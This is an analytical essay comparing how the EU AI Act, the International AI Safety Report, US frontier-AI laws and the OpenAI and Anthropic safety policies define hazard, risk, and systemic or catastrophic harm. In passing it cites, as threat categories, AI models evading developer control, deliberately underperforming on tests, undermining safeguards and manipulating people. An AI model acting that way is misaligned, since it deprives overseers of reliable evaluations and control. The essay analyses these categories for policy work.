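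The harmonised standards are late as well. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but Golpayegani and colleagues (2026) report that they have still not appeared. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 gives companies some extra time by postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the standards appear, each company has to decide for itself how to turn Article 3(2) into a working procedure.

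### Are the Act's risk tiers really hazard classes?

The Act is best known for its risk tiers. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* lists four. Uses with unacceptable risk are illegal, and high-risk uses must meet strict requirements. Limited-risk uses must be transparent, so a chatbot may have to make clear that it is a machine. Minimal-risk uses are largely free of rules. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, product suggestions and computer games among the vast majority of applications that present no particular risks.

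The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a questionnaire for companies, shows how to find a system's tier without calculating a probability. Its first question is whether the system falls into one of the areas in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement or migration. The next is whether the system poses a "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights.

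Likelihood can play a loose part in this second question. Under Article 6, a system in a listed area can avoid the high-risk tier if it does something minor, such as removing duplicate job applications, unless it profiles people. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whom it could affect, but the final Article 3 leaves that definition out.

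The results can look odd to anyone who expects the tiers to follow the amount of harm. Suppose one program screens 1,000 qualified job applicants a year and wrongly rejects one of them, while a rival program wrongly rejects 100. Both are in the high-risk tier and have the same duties. Now suppose a spam filter handles a billion messages a year and wrongly hides one in 100,000:

1,000,000,000 messages × 1/100,000 = 10,000 hidden messages a year

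If even a few of those messages are job offers, the filter could cause more people to miss out on a job than the better of the two screening programs, yet almost no rules apply to it.

The tiers resemble the hazard classes for chemicals and nuclear sites. Lawmakers made one judgement about a whole category, and the law applies it to each product in the category regardless of how often that product goes wrong. Some of the outright bans are stricter still. For example, a company may not build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, even if nobody would come to harm.

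The AI Act's tiers differ from hazard classes in two important ways, however. The Act sorts uses, whereas a hazard class describes what a thing could do wherever it is. The same language model can be minimal-risk in a computer game and high-risk when it screens job applicants. A use already includes some information about exposure, such as who the system will affect and what they stand to lose. The Act's tiers can also take safeguards into account. When the US Department of Energy grades a nuclear site, it assumes that the sprinklers fail, but under the Act a system can leave the high-risk tier if it only does preparatory work for a decision that a person makes.

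The AI Act's approach to risk is probably closest to the generic risk approach in EU chemicals law, which makes broad assumptions about exposure. The Act makes similar assumptions about what happens when software helps choose who gets a job or a university place.

Once a system is in the high-risk tier, the Act becomes more like a risk-based law. Article 9 requires the provider to estimate the risks, reduce them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. As with chemicals, classification comes first and the full risk assessment afterwards. The provider of the worse screening program should therefore have more work than its rival, even though both programs are in the same tier, but how much more will depend largely on the missing standards.

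### Three meanings of systemic risk

The tiers apply to AI systems, meaning finished products with a use. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses to sort this way. Its main category for these models is "systemic risk", which it defines in an unusual way.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Those effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model and the people who use them.

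High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. A model that was among the best in 2024 could drop out of the category by 2027, while remaining just as dangerous, because other models had improved.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists this threshold alongside the other ways a model can enter the Act's systemic-risk category. Like the plutonium thresholds for nuclear sites, the figure does not measure the likelihood of an accident. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that it does not belong in the category.

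*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a provider should do next. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies show they comply with the Act. A company that signs it agrees to identify its model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process.

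The Code reintroduces probability, at least in its wording. Where its list of systemic risks is unclear, signatories agree to interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm in Article 3(2). The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and calls for companies to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. Justice Marshall's dissent in the benzene case rested on a similar concern about scientific uncertainty.

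METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, shows how a company might apply the Code. It always selects the same four systemic risks:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

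The template then grades each risk by what the model can do. One level for cyberattacks begins when a model has a 50% chance of solving hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. This measures hazard, because it leaves out how many people would try to use the model for an attack and how many would succeed. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these particular levels.

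In finance, systemic risk has an older meaning. EU law on financial supervision uses the term for a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. The usual example is the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, which spread quickly to other banks that had lent to it or held similar assets. A bank is systemic mainly because the rest of the system depends on it, not because it is especially good at anything.

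The AI Act instead defines systemic risk by the model's abilities. If one person used an advanced model to build a biological weapon, the Act would treat that as a systemic risk, even though no connected institutions would have to fail. If hundreds of banks used the same mediocre model to make loans, and it failed at all of them on the same day, a financial regulator would see a systemic risk. The Act's definition might not cover it, because the danger would not be specific to the most advanced models.

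In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "systemic risks" to mean risks that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". This is close to the opposite of the Act's definition. They note the difference in their glossary, which was probably necessary because Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the working groups that wrote the Code.

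| Event | AI Act and Code | International AI Safety Report | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advanced model helps someone build a biological weapon | Systemic | Malicious use | Not systemic |
| People lose control of an advanced model | Systemic | Malfunction | Not systemic |
| AI puts large numbers of people out of work | Possibly systemic, but not one of the four standard risks | Systemic | Not systemic unless it also disrupts the financial system |
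| Hundreds of banks rely on an ordinary model that fails | Probably not systemic | Probably systemic | Systemic |

A company that promises to manage "systemic risk" could mean any of these. If it has signed the Code, it most likely intends the meaning in the first column.

### How the International AI Safety Report changed its definitions

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) came out in January 2025 and the latest in February 2026. Both define risk by probability and severity, as the AI Act does, but several glossary entries differ between them.

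| Term | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability and severity of a harm that comes from developing, deploying or using AI | "The combination of the probability and severity of a harm" |
| Hazard | "Any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm", with social disruption and environmental damage among the examples | Same definition, with only loss of life and injury as examples |
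| Safety | "The property of avoiding harmful outputs" | The property of "being unlikely to cause harm" |
| Marginal risk | Added risk compared with "a relevant baseline", such as non-AI technology | Added risk beyond that from "existing models or other technologies" |

The change to the definition of risk is small, because readers of a report on AI will already assume that the harm comes from AI. The shorter list of examples for hazard fits the narrower scope of the 2026 edition, which leaves out subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental damage. Social disruption could still count as a hazard, because the list of examples was never complete.

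The new definition of safety matters more. The hospital's system gets one order in 100,000 wrong. It is hard to call the system safe under the 2025 wording, because it does not always avoid harmful outputs. Under the 2026 wording, it could be safe if the hospital considers that error rate low enough. The 2026 definition is closer to Guide 51, which also allows a safe product to carry some risk.

The definition of marginal risk has changed in a way that could favour developers. Suppose five companies already sell models that can help an amateur make a dangerous toxin, and a sixth company releases a model that is equally good at it. The sixth model adds a good deal of risk compared with having only textbooks and search engines, but very little compared with the other five models. The 2025 definition left room for either comparison, but the 2026 definition explicitly includes existing models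 in the baseline.

Both editions kept the most unusual part of the definition of hazard, the phrase "event or activity". Guide 51 instead defines a hazard as a *source* of harm. Gipiškis and colleagues use the ISO term "risk source" and note that some other standards use "hazard" for much the same idea. The Report's wording looks closer to that of disaster planning. The UN's disaster agency defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause loss of life, injury, social disruption or environmental damage. Defining a hazard as an event works well in that field because hazards such as earthquakes are events.

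The Report's definition works less well for an AI model that nobody is using. Suppose a company has trained a model that could give useful instructions for making a pathogen, and has stored it on a server. Under Guide 51, the model is already a hazard because it is a potential source of harm. Under the Report's definition, the hazard is harder to identify. It could be the training, which is an activity, or someone asking the model for the instructions, which is an event. A tester who follows Guide 51 would examine what the model can do, while one who takes the Report's definition literally might list possible misuses and accidents, and could overlook an ability that nobody has thought of a use for.

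The Report itself shows little sign that the definition had this effect, since both editions cover capabilities at length. It is a scientific review and makes no specific policy recommendations, so nobody has to follow its glossary. The problem would be more serious if a regulator copied the definition into a rule requiring companies to list their hazards.

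## How large must a harm be before a policy or law calls it catastrophic?

The definitions of risk in the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC Guide 51 cover harm of any size, from a broken wrist to a pandemic. AI companies' safety policies and the newer American laws mostly deal with the largest harms, which they call catastrophic or severe, so they need a threshold for what counts. These thresholds range from 51 deaths to the end of civilisation, and OpenAI has published two that differ by a factor of at least 40.

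### OpenAI's three definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could kill or severely harm "many individuals", or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition covered threats to human existence as well as smaller disasters. It gave a rough threshold for economic damage but not for the number of people harmed. How many counts as "many" depends on the kind of event, since a toll of sixty deaths that is high for a road accident would be low for a war.

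Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025, uses the term "severe harm" instead of "catastrophic". Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures also cover smaller harms.

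In May 2026 the company added a document about its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic risk" for the dangers that either law covers. These include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the new figures are much lower:

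2,000 deaths ÷ 50 deaths = 40 times lower

$200 billion ÷ $1 billion = 200 times lower

OpenAI did not lower its own threshold, however. It still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside the new document, and notes that the older one "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

The lower figures had little effect on what OpenAI tests for. In 2025 its "High" level for biological and chemical weapons began when a model could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Tier 2 in the 2026 document has almost the same wording, and the top levels for biological weapons and cyberattacks also carried over nearly unchanged. A tester would look for much the same abilities under both documents, even though the 2025 threshold was thousands of deaths and the 2026 document covers events that kill 51 people. This is probably because no test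 can show whether a novice's weapon would kill 60 people or 6,000.

OpenAI's list of dangers did change. It tracked persuasion in 2023, dropped it as a tracked category in 2025, and included "harmful manipulation" in 2026, which is one of the four systemic risks in METR's template for the EU's Code of Practice. European law is a likelier reason for the addition than the lower figures for catastrophic harm, because an influence campaign is unlikely to kill 50 people in a single incident.

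### Policies without figures

Anthropic, by contrast, has removed numerical examples of catastrophe from its policy. The first version, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses specific legal thresholds, such as California's, in a separate compliance document.

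The plain meaning of "catastrophic" is not very plain. A newspaper would call an explosion that killed 300 people a catastrophe, but the explosion would not destabilise any global system. A footnote on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is more helpful. It limits that category to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Countries have reported roughly 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, so the comparison with OpenAI's legal document is:

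7,000,000 deaths ÷ 50 deaths = 140,000 times higher

The COVID-19 comparison applies only to new kinds of weapons. For known ones, the policy refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and leaves the reader to judge what that means.

Other developers were also divided on whether to use figures. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to "severe harm" without giving a number of deaths. Meta's 2025 framework described catastrophic outcomes as devastating and possibly irreversible for humanity, also without a number. xAI's August 2025 policy used figures of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

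A company can reasonably argue that any figure would be false precision, since nobody can forecast these death tolls. But without a figure, outsiders cannot show that the company has misapplied its own policy. If Anthropic decided that a danger to 10,000 people was not catastrophic, a critic could disagree but would have no numerical threshold to cite.

### The legal definitions

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, set the pattern for American law. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

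- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model). It also excludes harm from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

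New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured. The amended act follows California's definition. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that a June 2026 federal draft largely matched the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk.

In July, the sponsors of that draft introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps California's figures, single-incident rule and exclusions. However, help with a weapon no longer has to be "expert-level", only unavailable to the public, and the list of weapons now includes cyber weapons. The bill also says that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. It went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and one of its sponsors, Representative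 Lori Trahan, has since produced a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count the *FRONTIER Act* among three serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December.

The addition of cyber weapons could cover attacks that California's law may miss. Suppose a criminal directs a model, step by step, to write software that shuts down the ventilators in several hospitals. California's rule on cyberattacks may not apply, because a human was overseeing the model, and the state's list of weapons does not include software. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the same attack counts if the criminal could not have got the help from a public source.

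The meaning of "public" could also be disputed. Suppose again that five companies sell models that can help an amateur make a toxin, and a sixth releases an equally capable one. The exclusion for public information would not protect the sixth company, because information from other foundation models does not count as public. But the July text's separate rule about help with weapons requires only that the help not be "publicly available". The company's lawyers might argue that the five chatbots already on sale make such help publicly available, and a court would have to decide.

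These laws put a number on the severity of a catastrophic risk but not on its probability. ISO/IEC Guide 51 combines the two. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of killing 60 people in a single attack, and another has a 90% chance of killing 40. The expected deaths are:

1% × 60 = 0.6

90% × 40 = 36

The second model is 60 times more dangerous by this measure, but only the first can pose a catastrophic risk, and only if a court accepts 1% as "material".

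A definition with a lower dollar figure can still exclude harms that one with a higher figure counts. OpenAI's 2025 definition counts economic damage of any kind, whereas the laws count only property damage or loss. Suppose an attack closed every American bank for a month without stealing or destroying anything. The economy could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in output. OpenAI's policy would count that as severe harm, but it is much less clear how much of it would be a loss of property under the laws.

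### What happened to serious injuries?

The most natural reading of California's law is that deaths and serious injuries are counted together, whereas OpenAI's summary in the Frontier Governance Framework mentions only deaths. Suppose a cyberattack on a chemical plant kills 10 people, blinds 100 and does $200 million of damage. The total under California's law would be 110 people, more than twice the number required, but only the 10 deaths would count under OpenAI's summary, far too few to meet its threshold.

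The omission probably has little legal effect. OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including", so they are examples, and it states elsewhere in the document that systemic risks cover everything California calls catastrophic. But employees who worked only from the summary could leave out a danger that the law requires them to assess. The omission is also odd because OpenAI's 2025 policy counts grave injuries, even though its threshold is much higher.

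Small errors in summarising these thresholds are common. For example, Rep. Trahan's office (2026) gives the FRONTIER Act's figure as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, which would include exactly 50, but the bill requires more than 50.

### Two imaginary disasters

In one hypothetical disaster, a single cyberattack causes 60 deaths and $2 billion in property damage. In another, a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who are ill or in distress, and 500 of them die over a year, each after a separate conversation. The definitions apply to risks, so the question is whether a foreseeable risk of each disaster would have counted as catastrophic or severe.

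| Text | One cyberattack, 60 deaths and $2 billion | 500 deaths in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's beta framework (2023) | Yes, if 60 people are "many" | Probably yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | No, too small | No, too small |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes | Not by its figures |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
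| California's SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it | Yes, if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or evaded control | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Yes, even if a person directed the model, provided its help was not publicly available | No |

The second disaster kills more than eight times as many people but is harder to fit into any of these definitions. The oldest and vaguest text is the most likely to include it.

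The chatbot deaths fall outside California's law for two reasons. First, each conversation is most naturally a separate incident with one death, so no incident comes near 50 deaths. Second, bad advice is not on the law's list of causes. The chatbot has not helped to make a weapon, attacked a computer or escaped anyone's control, and giving bad advice is not normally murder or assault. Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore not be enough for the law to cover the deaths.

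The single-incident rule can also exclude faster harms. If a model caused one accident a month that killed 45 people, 540 people would die in a year without any accident reaching the threshold, while a single accident that killed 51 would reach it.

It is not always clear what counts as a single incident. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines a "critical safety incident" but not an incident. Suppose that all 500 chatbot deaths resulted from one faulty update. The company would call them 500 incidents, and the families' lawyers might say there was only one. Insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center spent years in court over a similar question after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The policies paid out per "occurrence", and the two sides disagreed about whether the two plane strikes were one occurrence or two.

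There is a good argument for treating sudden disasters separately. When a product kills people one at a time, somebody can notice the first few deaths and withdraw it, and families can sue. A pandemic or a large cyberattack may leave no time for that. OpenAI made a similar judgement in 2025, when it chose to track only dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. But the argument depends on somebody noticing the early deaths. A death after a private conversation looks like an individual tragedy, and it may take a long time for anyone to see a pattern.

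EU law can more easily cover gradual harm, because its definition of systemic risk mentions public health and doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. The 500 deaths might qualify if the danger were specific to the most advanced models. OpenAI's 2026 document also covers EU systemic risks, so its figures may not determine how the company should classify those deaths.

### Anthropic's draft bill

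In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damages. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

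The draft bill uses the same figures as California's SB 53, which Anthropic (2026) had already recommended that lawmakers follow in defining catastrophic risk in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. California uses the figures to determine which dangers a company must plan for and report on, while the draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model, so it matters more if a danger falls just short. The draft's list of causes also looks shorter than California's. According to Politico's description, a model that helped somebody make nerve gas would not qualify unless it had also evaded control or the plot involved a cyberattack.

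TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the figures, remarking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently weren't a problem. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics accused Anthropic of letting technology firms dictate "acceptable body counts".

Any threshold, including the one already in California's law, can be mocked for excluding harms just below it, such as 49 deaths when the threshold is 50. But no evaluator could predict before release that a model would kill 49 people and not 51. A more realistic problem is that a regulator may have good evidence of danger but no way to show how many people would die or how soon, as happened to OSHA with benzene. The word "imminent" may therefore matter more than the number 50. If terrorists would need two years to build a weapon with a model's help, the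 company could argue that the risk was not imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, focuses instead on procedure. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

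An Anthropic spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and Anthropic would revise it. Neither statement, as reported, addressed the figures.

An Illinois bill uses a similar threshold to almost the opposite effect. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability if their models caused the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill. California's law gives a company more duties when the possible disaster is larger, whereas SB 3444 could leave a developer liable for 60 deaths but not for 160.

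### Why would a company keep two definitions?

The law sets the threshold companies must use in a legal document, but they have good reason not to use it for everything. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. A theft of that size exceeds California's threshold for property loss, even though it injures nobody. It would make little sense to prepare for it in the same way as for a new pandemic.

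Anthropic says it wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than expand to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect its evolving practices, which can go beyond what the law requires.

There is probably also a more self-interested reason. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so any extra promise in that document would become a legal duty. This gives companies an incentive to put the minimum in the legal document and their ambitions in a voluntary one. Voluntary policies are also easier to change. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between February and July 2026.

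The two definitions make it easy to compare companies wrongly. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each build a model that could help someone carry out a biological attack that kills 500 people. OpenAI would report a systemic risk in its legal document. Anthropic could truthfully say that its model posed no catastrophic risk as its Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term. A reader comparing the two statements would conclude that OpenAI's model was more dangerous, although the models are identical in this respect.

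Comparing the documents each company writes for California would be fairer, because the law gives both the same definition. But that definition has no upper levels, so a model that could kill 60 people and one that could kill 60 million both pose a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53. Readers have to go back to the voluntary policies to tell them apart.

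## Do company safety policies measure hazard or risk?

The upper levels in the companies' voluntary policies are mostly capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a novice make a known weapon. These thresholds measure hazard, as ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it, because they are based on what a model could do, not on how often harm would follow.

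How companies test for a threshold supports this reading. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model "might be able to help someone do" or might do alone. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, run it at its highest settings and add the best supporting software available. They want to know how much help a determined attacker could get if the refusals failed. The US Department of Energy grades nuclear sites in much the same way.

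Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also treats capabilities as hazards. In Chin's outline of a biological attack, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same abilities could help with medical research. Chin adds that developers' capability tests often resemble safety engineers' hazard analysis.

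OpenAI considers risk when it chooses its thresholds, setting them where it expects a "meaningful increase in risk of severe harm". But testing a model against a threshold still measures only hazard, just as checking a car against a speed limit measures its speed and not its chance of an accident.

A few thresholds are harder to classify as measures of hazard alone. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, applies only if people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Reliance and access are forms of exposure, so the same model could be below the threshold when used as a chatbot and above it when it helps to train its successor. OpenAI also considers a model's "propensity" as well as its ability when it studies two dangers, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards.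 Propensity, or how readily a model does something, is closer to a probability than ability is.

### The same test score with different losses

An invented example of fraud shows how far hazard and risk can diverge. Suppose criminals attempt 100 large frauds a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victims $50 million. The expected loss is:

100 attempts × 1% × $50 million = $50 million a year

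A new AI model then raises the success rate to 3%:

100 attempts × 3% × $50 million = $150 million a year

Now suppose the developer adds safeguards that stop 90 of the 100 attempts from using the model. Those 90 go ahead without it and succeed at the old rate:

(90 × 1% + 10 × 3%) × $50 million = $60 million a year

The safeguards remove nine-tenths of the loss the model added. But the model's test score is the same in the last two cases, because testers measure what it can do without safeguards. The score would also stay the same if the model made fraud so cheap that criminals tried it 500 times a year, even though the expected loss without safeguards would then be $750 million.

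The test is still useful, since it is where the 3% comes from, at least roughly. Somebody has to find the other figures elsewhere.

### What happens after a model crosses a threshold

Companies assess both test scores and safeguards. When a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the residual risk. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to top management. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

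This second stage is about risk, because OpenAI commits to evaluating how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place. It also notes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability, as the fraud example shows. However, OpenAI gives no probability at which a risk counts as sufficiently minimised. In the fraud example, the policy would allow the committee either to accept an expected loss of $60 million or to insist on $51 million.

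OpenAI's policy therefore uses hazard to decide which models need a full assessment, then judges risk to decide what to do with them. EU pesticide law and the AI Act's high-risk tier follow a similar order. The weakness of this approach is that when a model scores below the threshold, the committee can conclude that no further action is necessary, however many people will use the model.

### OpenAI's five criteria

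In its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability and sets a threshold for it only if the danger it poses meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Fears with no identifiable mechanism |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for |
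| Severe | A plausible way to cause harm above OpenAI's high bar | Smaller disasters, including the fraud example |
| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of about 2021 | Harms that were already possible at the same scale and cost, for the same people |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody has a feasible way to remedy | Slow harms that society could still correct |

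The five criteria amount to a test for hazards with a minimum severity, because none of them measures how likely the harm is. "Plausible" comes closest, but it requires only that there be a path to the harm. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of happening this year could pass as easily as one with an even chance.

The "net new" criterion excludes less than its name suggests, because an old crime counts as new if AI lets people commit it on a larger scale, at a lower cost or with less skill. A model that tripled the success rate of fraud might well meet this criterion, but it would then fail the severity criterion because $150 million is far below OpenAI's threshold.

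Unlike the other criteria, "measurable" describes the state of testing, not the danger. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in 2025 and made them a research category, which it studies without setting thresholds. One of its reasons was that building a bomb still requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which affects how likely an attack is. Another, which would apply even if the danger were growing, was that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

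Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. Guide 51 does not filter hazards by severity at the start. A company that does so saves work but may have no record of a small hazard that later grows.

### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

Under its 2025 criteria, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. It said that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks did not fit its criteria. It did not specify which criterion they failed, although it referred to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence. It said it would instead deal with persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating covert influence operations.

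Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune at the time that the decision was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and people in authoritarian states.

OpenAI's reasoning also has a problem, because a danger that only society as a whole can fix may still be large. Pandemics also need society-wide preparation, and OpenAI tracks biological weapons. A ban on political campaigning is a safeguard that limits how people use a persuasive model, but it doesn't show how persuasive next year's model will be. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion, but without a threshold, no finding would automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

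In OpenAI's defence, persuasion is hard to fit into a policy of this kind. A tester can check whether a model's instructions for growing a virus are correct, but it is much harder to show that a model changed an election. The damage from persuasion would also usually build up slowly enough for other people to respond. If OpenAI wanted a short list of sudden, measurable disasters, leaving persuasion out was consistent with that aim, and the critics may actually disagree with the criteria.

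### From AI Safety Levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic has moved further from hazard towards risk, at least in its written policy. In the original 2023 version, an AI Safety Level described both a model and the safeguards it needed, much as people speak of a "level 4 virus" and a "level 4 laboratory". In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to safeguards and created separate capability thresholds. By March 2025 it had concluded that such thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", unlike the biosafety levels that inspired the scheme.

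Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the levels for future models. Anthropic still uses them to describe the protections on existing models, but calls a fixed list of controls for abilities that don't exist yet "overly rigid". It now recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make "a strong argument" about the danger. For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument is about risk, because it depends on the safeguards and the attackers as well as the model.

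Anthropic publishes its own arguments in Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and cover the whole company instead of one model. For each danger, the company must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards.

The change makes compliance harder for outsiders to judge, because auditors can check whether a company has installed a list of controls but may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ultimately judge. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Even when a company has good reasons to abandon a rigid rule, doing so can leave people who had planned around it worse off.

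### Do the Risk Reports state probabilities?

The overall ratings are in words. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic rated the risk that a misaligned model would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the same kind of risk as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, and rated the risk from new kinds of weapon as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

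These words rank the risks but do not show their size. The April rating indicated that the risk had gone up, but the risk could have doubled or risen a hundredfold and still been "very low". The higher August rating did not come from a calculation either. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". It seems to have chosen the higher rating as a precaution.

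In August, Anthropic set up something like a calculation of misalignment risk. It defined the risk as an expected amount of harm, as in the fraud example, split it into parts, and broke those parts down into probabilities. It argued that most of these probabilities were "low", "very low" or "somewhat low". These ratings can't be multiplied, so the formula organises the argument but doesn't produce a figure.

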